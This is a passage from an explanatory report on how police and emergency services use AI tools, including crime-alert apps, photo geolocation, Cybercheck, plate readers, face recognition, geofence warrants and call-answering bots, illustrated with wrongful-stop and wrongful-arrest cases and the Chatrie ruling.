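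Maul couldn't tell what the software might have taken for a homicide. Speech models sometimes invent words. In a 2024 study cited by Cowboy State Daily, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through OpenAI's Whisper model and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Nothing shows that this happened in Gillette. The entry was marked as edited by a user, so a person may have changed the wording.

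In December 2025, an AI crime app falsely reported that someone had shot a teenager in downtown Columbia, Missouri. According to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*, police chief Jill Schlude said the app had attributed the shooting to dispatches from three counties outside Columbia's jurisdiction. One was in the Kansas City area and another in the south-east of the state. The alert also cited "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist, although Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County. The app seems to have combined unrelated dispatches from elsewhere and placed the resulting incident in Columbia.

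In July 2026, an app falsely reported that a police officer in Waco, Texas, had been hurt in a shooting. A police spokesperson said in KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* that the app had merged traffic from two radio channels, one of which was carrying a training exercise. In Longmont, Colorado, the app CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire although the linked recording contained no location, according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. The city had received no report of such a fire.

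These cases came to light because they were alarming, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area on the day of the false fire alert, and Firehouse found accurate summaries among them, including one of a real fire beside a road. Another CrimeRadar report, on an incident at a shop in Greenfield, Massachusetts, described the events correctly but gave the time as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32 p.m. The three-hour error matches the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so a time-zone setting may have caused it.

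False alerts also prompt calls to the emergency services. In Orange, Massachusetts, an app's summary misreported a person's name, spoken over the radio, as "shooter at Town Hall", and police in neighbouring Athol rang Orange's chief to ask about it. After a false report of a shooting in Sumrall, Mississippi, a school asked police whether it should lock down. A dispatcher who receives several such calls may mistake the callers for witnesses, when they have all read the same distorted version of police radio traffic. Asking callers whether they saw the incident or read about it would distinguish witnesses from people responding to an alert.

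Citizen, another crime app, works in a similar way to CrimeRadar. It sent out AI alerts that staff looked at only afterwards, according to a 404 Media report cited in Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*.

### Working out where someone took a photograph

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can use the contents of a photograph to estimate where it was taken. The language on a shop sign suggests a country, and a telephone code on the same sign may suggest a city. Road markings, plants and building styles narrow the area further. The model learns these associations from large numbers of pictures with text attached. Such clues rarely identify a single address unless the picture includes a readable street sign or a distinctive building.

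Researchers usually test these systems by measuring the share of photographs they place within a given distance of the true location. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of photographs from around the world, *SpotAgent* (2026) reports 14.12% within 1 kilometre and 40.36% within 25 kilometres. It lists an earlier system, GRE Suite, at 85.7% within 2,500 kilometres and 51.7% within 200 kilometres, but only 11.3% within 1 kilometre.

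Results are much better on pictures like those people post on social media. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of such pictures within 1 kilometre, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60%. IDEFICS, a fully open-source family of models, reached 5% at most. The gap between 61% and SpotAgent's 14% probably reflects differences in the photographs at least as much as in the software, so a police force would learn little from either figure unless its pictures resembled those in the test. Even an answer correct to within 1 kilometre leaves a large area to search, equal to about 6,300 suburban plots of 500 square metres.

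*Where on Earth?* (2025) tested how well 13 AI models with search tools could work out where pictures were taken. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.32% across the tasks. When a picture held few clues, searching the web and reasoning for longer did not guarantee better answers. Models also scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, so good results in one region may not hold in another. These tests cover models from 2025 and early 2026, and later ones may be more accurate.

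A model can also state how confident it is in its answer. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that, for some models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, higher confidence generally went with better accuracy. Confidence was much less reliable for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated higher confidence than o3, although the two performed about equally well on one set of photographs. An investigator can reasonably use a tested model's confidence to decide which of its answers to look at first, but can't assume that nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right unless someone has checked the model on pictures from known places.

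A required answer format can also hide a guess. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes a test, IMAGEO-Bench, in which a model must give an address, coordinates and a confidence score for each photograph. The model has to fill in the address even if the photograph supports only a city. Police software with the same required fields would display a street address even when the evidence supports only "somewhere in Tulsa".

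Investigators often have indoor photographs of a kidnapping or trafficking victim, which contain few outdoor clues. Raven, a tool from the company Graylark, compares details of the room with pictures in short-term rental listings on sites such as Airbnb and Vrbo, looking for the same room even from another angle. The Lithuanian news site tv3.lt reports that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office use it. Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, wrote on LinkedIn that a picture of a washing machine or dryer can be enough. The tv3.lt report cites no independent test of this claim.

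Matching a photograph to an online listing is easier to check than an estimate from general clues, because an investigator can compare details such as scratches on the floor. A match may still be wrong if a landlord has furnished several flats identically, and any match is false if the room was never advertised online. Even a correct match doesn't show when the photograph was taken, and the victim may have left weeks ago. Booking records for the relevant dates would provide an independent check. Airbnb told reporters that it is trying to limit automated copying of its listings, and the property site Zillow is considering legal action over copying, so the collection of listings may become less complete.

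### Cybercheck and the Mendoza case

The Canadian company Global Intelligence claimed that its Cybercheck system could find people from the traces they leave online, and sold it to American police for as little as $309 a case. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports how the company's founder, Adam Mosher, explained the system under oath. It combined a person's names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile", then used more than 700 algorithms and public data to work out which wireless devices that profile had connected with, and when. A police employee entered a few details of the case, and the system produced a report without further human involvement.

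On 2 August 2020, two men in Akron, Ohio, fired at a family who had just parked in a driveway, killing 20-month-old Tyree Halsell. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza and obtained a warrant for his phone's location data from Sprint. They also served Google with a geofence warrant, a demand for information about devices near a place at a given time. Neither search put Mendoza or his devices at the scene, though he could have left his phone elsewhere.

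According to a Cybercheck report received in August 2022, Mendoza's cyber profile had made contact with two wireless devices near 1228 Fifth Avenue, where the shooting happened, shortly after 9 p.m. The report's stated accuracy was 93.13%. Prosecutors charged Mendoza with murder.

Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then noticed that the report placed him at the scene on 20 August, 18 days after the shooting. The police employee had apparently asked about that date instead of 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date, but everything else was identical, including the devices, the time of day and the accuracy figure. The company stood by both reports and told Wired that it is not uncommon to find the same profile and device at one location on different dates. For both reports to be right, Mendoza would have had to make contact with the same devices at the same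 time of day for the same length of time on both dates. More likely, the result didn't depend on the date, in which case it was not evidence of where he was on the night of the shooting.

Malarcik subpoenaed Mosher and hired a digital forensics expert to examine the software. Malarcik says experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code for searching public websites, while Mosher had testified to a million lines. Mosher also testified that the system doesn't record where its data comes from or how it calculates its accuracy figures, so nobody could check the reports against their sources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Wired that finding out whether a device contacted a network requires intercepting the signal or having the logs of the device or network, none of which is public data.

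Malarcik asked for a Daubert hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a trial. Two days before the hearing, prosecutors decided not to use Cybercheck. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. His plea doesn't show that the report was right, and because prosecutors had withdrawn it, no judge in his case ruled on its reliability. The same office withdrew Cybercheck reports in three other cases, involving four men charged with murder. Juries had already convicted two other men in trials where the defence didn't challenge the tool, and an appeal court upheld both convictions.

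Brad Gessner, the chief counsel in the prosecutor's office, defended the earlier cases by saying that some of Cybercheck's findings matched what detectives had found on their own. Such a match is an independent check only if the police hadn't already given Cybercheck the same information. In Mendoza's case, they supplied his name, the address and a date, and the report placed him at that address on that date.

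Mosher testified in 2022 that only one of about 2,900 location searches had been wrong, but several police clients reported errors. An Ohio investigator wrote that an email address in one report had never existed, according to the email provider. A detective in Aurora, Colorado, reported that Cybercheck had linked a suspect to a router in a house, but that the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never had a router by that name. In Mississippi, an analyst who used Cybercheck to look for a missing child said its information on possible suspects was "completely false".

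Cybercheck produced one apparently correct location in a child abduction. Police in South Elgin, Illinois, were looking for Kayla Unbehaun, who had disappeared in 2017 aged nine, and her mother, whom they accused of abducting her. A Cybercheck report placed the two in Oregon, but it came with no supporting evidence, so Sergeant Dan Eichholz couldn't use it to get a search warrant. In 2023 a shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother from a television programme, and Kayla was reunited with her father. Eichholz later learned that Kayla and her mother had been living in Oregon until several months earlier.

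## From a match to a person: faces, number plates and phones near a scene

Cybercheck was supposed to take a suspect's name and find where he had been. Police more often start with a face on video, a number plate or the place and time of a crime, and need a name. Software can find one in seconds by searching stored records, but an arrest depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system found a similar record, that the record belongs to the person or vehicle the police are looking for, and that this person committed the crime.

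| Claim | Number plate | Face | Phone near a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The photograph shows the listed number, from the listed state. | A trained examiner finds the two faces alike. | The reading's radius and time fit the scene. |
| Identity | The list entry is current and describes this vehicle. | Something other than the face, such as a payment record, points to the same person. | Evidence shows who was carrying the phone. |
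| Involvement | Evidence shows who was driving and what they did. | Evidence places the person at the scene and shows what they did. | Evidence shows what the person did there. |

### When more than half the hits are wrong

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false hits if it searches for something rare. Suppose cameras read 100,000 plates in a day, of which 10 are wanted. The system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other 99,990, which makes about 10 false hits. Police receive about 19 hits, of which 9, or 47%, are right. An officer who follows up a hit is therefore slightly more likely than not to stop an innocent driver, even though the supplier could truthfully say that the system clears 99.99% of innocent drivers.

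If 100 of the 100,000 plates were wanted, the same system would produce 90 true hits and still about 10 false ones, so about 90% of its hits would be right. To judge how far to trust a hit, a buyer therefore needs to know how common wanted plates are among those scanned, as well as the system's error rates.

A person can quickly remove many false hits by comparing each photograph with the wanted number. If they reject 9 of the 10 false hits, 9 true hits and 1 false one remain. Police in central Kentucky say their staff verify every hit before sending an officer, according to Z93 Country's *Central Kentucky police say flock cameras are helping solve crimes faster* (2026). Comparing the photograph with the number catches misread plates but not errors in the list, because a correctly read plate will still match a wrong entry.

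A search for one known plate produces few false hits, because the plate reader would have to misread another plate as exactly that number. A search for "a dark pickup" returns many vehicles that fit the description but are unconnected to the case.

### The Lexington search

At about 3 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, responded to a violent assault that had begun as a road-rage incident. The victim described a dark Ram 2500, a large pickup truck, but gave no plate number, according to LEX 18's *Lexington couple questions Flock cameras after lead mismatches their car*. Officers entered the description into the city's network of 125 cameras, supplied by Flock Safety.

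The search returned one truck. In WKMS's *Flock search that led Lexington police to surround wrong home intensifies debate* (2026), police spokesman Brian Hall attributed this to the time of day and said that police learned the plate number only after the search. Officers showed the camera's picture to the victim, who was "very confident" that it was the same vehicle.

The truck belonged to Will Penn, who says he had got home at 3:29 with food from a taco truck. His doorbell camera recorded the police arriving at 3:56. Penn says at least ten officers surrounded the house, where his 94-year-old grandmother also lives, and the footage shows one officer with his gun drawn before he knocked. Officers told Penn and his fiancée that they were not suspects, and left about ten minutes later. The police would not tell reporters how they had ruled out Penn's truck. Several days later, they still had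 not found the attacker.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the camera malfunctioned. It photographed Penn's truck, and police had not used it to search for a particular plate. But the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns on the issue, lists the case as an error in which a Flock camera misidentified the couple's vehicle. The police say it "was not a misidentification". That is a fair description of what the camera did, but officers surrounded the house because people had wrongly concluded that the truck was probably the attacker's.

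The victim's description contributed to the mistake. The police called it detailed, but many trucks share the same colour and model. Penn, a storm chaser, says his truck has a weather station, an antenna and a light bar on the roof. Officers could have asked the victim what was on the roof of the attacker's truck before showing the picture.

The other source was what officers inferred from the search. A single result meant only one matching truck had passed a camera during the search period, but the attacker could have taken a road without cameras. The victim's confirmation added little, because the search had selected the picture for its likeness to the victim's own description. Showing the victim several dark Rams and asking which, if any, was the attacker's would have been a harder test.

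### Brittney Gilliam's family in Aurora

On 2 August 2020, police officers in Aurora, a suburb of Denver, approached Brittney Gilliam's parked car with guns drawn after a police system had flagged her Dodge as stolen. She was in the car with her six-year-old daughter, her sister and two nieces, looking on her phone for a nail salon because the one they had gone to was closed. According to Atlanta Black Star, the police said the alert came from a plate scanner.

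The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle in Montana with the same plate number. Prosecutors found that officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes (Slevin, 2024, *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*). The girls lay face down in the car park. Officers handcuffed some of them and removed the cuffs after about eight and a half minutes. Gilliam said in her lawsuit that officers detained the family for more than two hours and refused her repeated requests to show them the car's registration.

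Prosecutors called the incident "unacceptable and preventable" but found no evidence that the officers had committed a crime, partly because the officers had followed their training for stopping a suspected stolen vehicle. The city suspended one officer for 160 hours, and in February 2024 Gilliam's lawyer announced a $1.9 million settlement.

In Aurora, the alert was for a motorcycle with Montana plates. Officers could have found the error by comparing it with the car in front of them, which matched neither detail. The same comparison in Lexington would have strengthened the mistaken lead, because Penn's truck fit the description. Officers there needed a fact that distinguished his truck from other dark Rams.

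### Other ways a plate hit goes wrong

Sometimes the camera does misread a plate. In February 2026 a misreading led police in Sherwood, Arkansas, to stop a family at gunpoint and handcuff both parents in front of their children. Carscoops reports that the officer didn't notice the difference between the plate and the alert in time. Police in Leitchfield, Kentucky, also made a traffic stop after a misread plate. They apologised and promised more training on the system's limits in a statement published with K105's *Leitchfield PD releases bodycam footage & statement*.

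In other cases the list is out of date. On 6 August 2026 officers near Milwaukee drew their guns on Amber Newell after a camera linked her car to a homicide investigation. The camera had read her plate correctly, but Milwaukee police were no longer interested in the car and had failed to delete the alert, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Newell said police had already stopped her over the same alert earlier that week. The officers who made that stop needed a way to get the entry removed, or at least warn the next patrol.

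An entry can also be too broad. The motoring journalist Tim Esterdahl was driving a borrowed Range Rover in Nebraska when police stopped him because of a stolen-plate alert. By his account, someone had reported one Jaguar Land Rover plate missing, but the alert covered several plates with the same beginning and ending. Sorting it out took about 90 minutes.

Police can wrongly suspect a driver even when a plate reader has identified the car correctly. Blaze Media's *Welcome to the new traffic stop, where it's your word against AI's* (2026) describes how police accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package. A doorbell camera had filmed a woman taking it, and plate readers had recorded Elser's car in the area. She had driven there for a tailor's appointment more than a quarter of a mile from the house. Her car's own cameras showed her passing through without stopping, and the authorities eventually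 dropped the summons. Police could have asked her for that video before accusing her.

### What a face search returns

Face-recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every stored face, and returns a ranked list of the closest candidates. Many systems also score each candidate by how alike the two faces look on the software's own scale, so a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person.

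A larger face database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him. If one stranger in a million would score as high as the top candidate, a search of 10 million faces should turn up about ten such strangers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers submit. In its continuing report on database searches, the best algorithms fail to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches of 12 million people. That figure applies to good portrait photographs, such as mugshots taken from the front in even light, of people who are in the database. NIST attributes most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor images.

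Pictures from a crime scene are often much worse than mugshots. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, compared results from NIST's tests in 2020. One leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% with good mugshots to 9.3% with pictures of people in everyday settings. Software has improved since, so 9.3% may now be too high, but a detective with a blurred video still can't count on an error rate of 0.1%.

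Neither figure measures the chance that a search will return an innocent person. An investigator's search often returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak the likeness. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on that list is innocent. NIST also tests software with a minimum score, set so that only 0.3% of searches for people not in the database return anyone. As in triage, this minimum also excludes some true matches.

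In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. In database searches, false matches were more common for Black women. The difference was much smaller in some of the most accurate algorithms, so a police force needs test results for the product it uses.

### Randal Reid's settlement

In November 2022, officers in Georgia stopped Randal Reid and told him he was wanted for crimes in Louisiana. Reid told the Associated Press that he had never visited the state (Fortune, 2023). Someone had used a stolen credit card to buy designer handbags near New Orleans. According to his lawsuit, a Jefferson Parish detective relied on a face-recognition match to get a warrant for Reid's arrest.

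The New York Times reported in 2023 that the detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention face recognition. The judge therefore had no reason to ask about the quality of the picture or the other candidates. Nobody had established whether Reid had been in Louisiana. The sheriff's office withdrew the warrant after his lawyers sent pictures of him that showed differences, such as a mole on his face.

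Reid spent nearly a week in jail. The sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the detective had broken the law.

### Angela Lipps, step by step

In April and May 2025, a woman used false identity documents to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the face on one of the documents through Clearview AI, which compares faces with pictures collected from the internet. The search returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee.

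West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo police, who had asked for it. In a statement to MPR News (2026), West Fargo police said they had lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city. Fargo police, who had the same lead, sought an arrest.

Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, said his detectives then "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks for its search, as FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports. A false document can carry somebody else's picture, so even a perfect match to that picture would not have identified the woman who used the document.

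A detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, build and hairstyle, according to PPC Land. The software had already selected Lipps because she resembled a face linked to the case, so the detective's comparison was not an independent check. Lipps says in her lawsuit that the two women's faces, builds and tattoos differ.

Most importantly, the police did not find out where Lipps had been. Her lawyers said in a statement published with KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that officers knew she lived in Tennessee. The lawyers had found no sign that anyone investigated whether she had travelled to North Dakota. No one from the department contacted her before her arrest. A prosecutor's office still asked for a warrant, and a judge found probable cause.

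About a dozen officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before she was transferred to North Dakota. The false lead explains only part of that time. FindLaw notes that she contested her extradition, and Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of the detention also involved unrelated probation violations.

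Her lawyer in North Dakota then obtained bank records that supported her account that she was in Tennessee when the frauds took place. The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. By her account, she had lost her home, car and belongings. Investigators could have sought the same records before asking for a warrant.

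In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged errors in the investigation. He also said that other people had come to the department's attention once it submitted all the surveillance photographs, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.

Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five temporary rules that Fargo adopted. Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, and a unit commander must approve each case in advance and track every submission. Only state or federal bodies may run the searches, and Fargo may not use another local department's system. These rules would have kept the West Fargo search out of the case, but none of them requires a detective to check where a candidate was before seeking an arrest.

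Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. The defendants deny violating her rights and say that investigators used other methods alongside face recognition. They admit that the department had no written policy on the technology and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* reported on 2 December 2026 that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

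### When a witness confirms the software's choice

Police often follow a face search with a photo line-up, in which a witness looks for the culprit among several pictures. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which reported Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. The buyer and his brother each viewed a line-up. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) identifies no other investigative steps. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, although he lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and his time cards showed that he had been at work.

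A line-up is weak confirmation of a face search because both rely on resemblance. The software may pick an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, and officers then place his picture among those of people who look like him. If the culprit's picture isn't there, the witness may choose the innocent man because he looks most like the person they remember. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, made this argument in a lawsuit on behalf of another man, Robert Dillon.

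Dillon's case began with a suspected attempted abduction in November 2023, when a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to the lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph security footage on a screen, and an investigator ran a search on the face in these low-resolution pictures. A police report listed Dillon as a 93% match, although he lived in Fort Myers, about 300 miles away.

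Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes several leads that police allegedly didn't follow. The man police were looking for had picked up a food order placed in advance, so there may have been a customer account and a payment record. The restaurant's manager also recognised him as a regular. The ACLU of Florida says that police searched plate-reader records, found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant, and left this out of their warrant application. The lack of hits was evidence in Dillon's favour, though not proof that he was elsewhere, since he could have used another car or avoided the cameras.

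Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident. The man in the restaurant remained unidentified while police pursued Dillon.

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom American police have arrested since 2019 because of false face matches. The true number may be higher, since some people never learn that software led police to them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed.

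In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit to continue. Alain Vizcay Osorio says that a detective had him arrested for cheque fraud because of a face match, and that he was not at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle what the detective did.

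### How a geofence warrant works

A geofence warrant, like the one police served on Google in the Mendoza case, starts from a place and time rather than a recorded plate or face. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the process in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which arose from a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. Cameras showed the robber apparently talking on a phone, but more than three weeks later police still hadn't identified him.

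Investigators obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes if the user had turned it on. The search area had a radius of 150 metres, enough for about 141 suburban plots of 500 square metres each.

Google first gave police records without names for the 19 users whose phones appeared in that circle within half an hour of the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Police then chose three, and Google supplied their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards. After further investigation, prosecutors charged him, and he pleaded guilty.

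The initial list of 19 included anyone nearby with Location History switched on. It could also miss a robber whose phone was off or not recording. The service could place a phone to within about 20 metres, so a phone recorded near the edge of the circle might have been on the other side of it. The police narrowed the list by looking for movements that fitted the robbery, but an innocent customer who left at the wrong moment could also have fitted.

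### How police came to arrest Jorge Molina

In March 2018 someone shot and killed Joseph Knight in Avondale, Arizona. Police had video of a white Honda Civic but couldn't read its plate. Data that Google supplied under a warrant placed a device linked to Jorge Molina's account near the shooting, and Molina owned a white Civic. Police arrested him in December 2018 and held him for nearly a week.

Someone else could have been using both the phone and the car, although the evidence from each appeared to confirm the other. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Molina had sometimes signed in to his Google account on other people's phones. His mother's former boyfriend had sometimes driven his car. A friend said Molina was at home with her at about the time of the shooting, and she and others supplied text messages and Uber receipts to support his account. Police released Molina and later arrested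 the former boyfriend.

Detectives inferred that Molina was near the shooting because a device signed in to his account was. They needed to find out which device had produced the location readings, who was carrying it and who had the car that night. Asking Molina who used his car and his account might have answered much of this before the arrest.

### What Chatrie decided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police had conducted a search under the Constitution when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion held that people can reasonably expect records of their phone's movements to be private, even if police obtain only two hours of data and even if the user has let a company collect it. Police will therefore normally need a valid warrant to obtain such data.

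The court sent the question of whether this warrant was valid back to the federal appeal court, which must consider whether police had good enough reasons for each stage and described precisely enough what they wanted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the search unconstitutional, because no judge supervised police as they narrowed the list from 19 users to three.

Chatrie himself may not benefit from the ruling. American courts can admit evidence from a faulty warrant if officers relied on the warrant in good faith, and the trial court had already ruled against him on that ground. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts the same result.

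Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but it had already moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. Other apps still collect locations, so the ruling remains relevant to warrants served on the companies that run them. It is still undecided whether any geofence warrant can meet the constitutional requirements.

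### Solved cases and what they can prove

Chatrie's case shows why police want these tools. Officers had watched the security footage and interviewed witnesses without learning who the robber was. The phone data then narrowed the possibilities to three people. But the Supreme Court noted uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

Plate readers can follow a car across boundaries that would slow officers down. In January 2026 Louisville police said their cameras had helped them trace a rental car and arrest a man accused of shooting four people at a cigar bar. Flock Safety's *Flock LPR Detects Fleeing Suspect Across Three States* (2026) reports that cameras detected a man accused of child sexual abuse in Alabama, Florida and Tennessee within 48 hours. Police arrested him in Kentucky three days later. According to James's *Amid increasing public unease with their products, Flock adds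 additional safeguard* (2026), supporters also cite recovered cars and rescued missing people. Police credit the cameras with some kidnapping rescues.

These accounts show that a search can contribute to an arrest, but companies and police forces choose which cases to publicise. They rarely issue press releases about searches that produce nothing or stops that end with an apology. A successful case also doesn't show what would have happened without the tool, because a witness or an ordinary phone record might have led police to the same person a day later.

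Police records may also omit a tool's contribution. Louisville Public Media's *In Louisville, half the people charged last year in license plate reader* (2026) found that the arrest citation for the cigar bar suspect didn't mention plate readers. Its reporters reviewed 177 citations from 2025 that did mention them, and half were for Black people, who make up about a quarter of the city's population. That difference could come from where the cameras are, which vehicles are on the list or whom officers choose to stop, and the citations alone can't separate these causes.

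Totals are more informative than selected cases. In 2019 James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in The New York Times that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches the previous year. These produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests, or about one for every seven requests. The searches seem to have often helped detectives, but an arrest doesn't show that the match was right. For readers to judge that, the department would also need to publish how many of the 998 arrests led to convictions, how many cases collapsed because police had the wrong person, and what other evidence officers had before each arrest.

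## AI that answers and ranks emergency calls

Staff handling an emergency call have a minute or two to check the software's output, while police in Fargo and Jacksonville had days or weeks to check a face match before they arrested anyone. If the software mishandles a call, someone who needs immediate help may have to wait. The likely harm depends on which of four tasks the software performs.

| Task | How a person gets involved | What a mistake can cost |
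|---|---|---|
| Answering a non-emergency line | The software transfers the call if it detects an emergency or the caller asks for a person. | A caller with an emergency gets a link to an online form. |
| Filtering repeat calls | The caller gives any answer except "yes", or stays on the line. | A caller with a different emergency hangs up, and nobody sends help. |
| Prompting a call-taker | A call-taker handles the call from the start. | The call-taker misses a question or follows a false alert. |
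| Recommending a slower response | A dispatcher accepts or ignores the recommendation. | A patient who needs an ambulance waits for hours. |

When software answers or filters a call, nobody else is listening, so a mistake usually goes uncorrected unless the software detects it or the caller notices. A call-taker who gets prompts from software can also hear the caller, but may still follow a wrong prompt.

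### Non-emergency lines

Ava, an AI assistant made by the Seattle company Aurelian, answers non-emergency calls in Kitsap and Snohomish counties in Washington State. KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a woman reports that someone broke into her car and took her purse. Ava asks where it happened and roughly what the purse and its contents were worth, then texts her a link to an online report. When another caller mentions following a drunk driver, the software labels the conversation a potential emergency and transfers it to a dispatcher. In Snohomish County, callers can also ask for a person, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*.

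Dispatchers review some calls only after the AI software, Ava, has handled them. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, a reporter made a test call about a car parked in a fire lane. After about three minutes, Ava said that a dispatcher would review the call and follow up if necessary. Ava also ranks non-emergency calls by urgency. If dispatchers review them in that order, a caller whom the software ranks too low may reach a person too late.

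In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI assistant nicknamed Lezle transfers callers to a dispatcher when they say trigger words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", according to Taylor. This rule is easy to test but depends on the caller's choice of words. A caller who says "My husband has gone grey and I can't wake him" is describing an emergency without using any of those three words. The rule would also transfer someone asking about a fire permit, but that takes up only a minute of a dispatcher's time, so a county can reasonably use a long list of trigger words.

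A longer list might not have prevented the county's early error with callers reporting crashes. Lezle apparently identified these calls correctly but wrongly sent the callers to an online form, so more accurate speech recognition would not have helped. A dispatcher who read the assistant's instructions before it went live could have spotted the problem.

The county's main performance figure would not have revealed the error either. Lezle took close to 5,000 calls in almost two months and handled more than half without a dispatcher, which the county says cut dispatchers' non-emergency workload by 56% over 30 days. If Lezle sent someone calling about a crash to a website, that call would count towards the reduction just as a correct answer about a warrant would. Dispatchers report errors to administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmer, but this depends on someone noticing the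 error.

Without these assistants, callers often face a long wait. Before Ava took over Snohomish County's non-emergency line, callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes because the staff who answered it also answered 911. Anyone who called that line with a real emergency would have waited too. Ava answers at once, so it can help such callers even if it misses some emergencies, as long as it transfers most of them quickly. Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls in the county since 2024. To know whether callers with emergencies are better off, the county would need to count how many of those calls were emergencies and measure how long each caller took to reach a person.

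### Repeat calls about a crash in New Orleans

The Orleans Parish Communication District runs 911 in New Orleans. During rush hour, a single crash can bring in hundreds of calls, and a caller with a different emergency may have to wait behind them. Since autumn 2023, the district has used software from the company Carbyne to answer some of these calls.

Reports differ on when the software answers a call. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* says that it takes calls made within 200 metres of a crash already in the dispatch system. A district press release, quoted in The Blaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026), says that all operators must also be busy. The district issued the release after complaining about a Shreveport Times story, which the newspaper has since rewritten.

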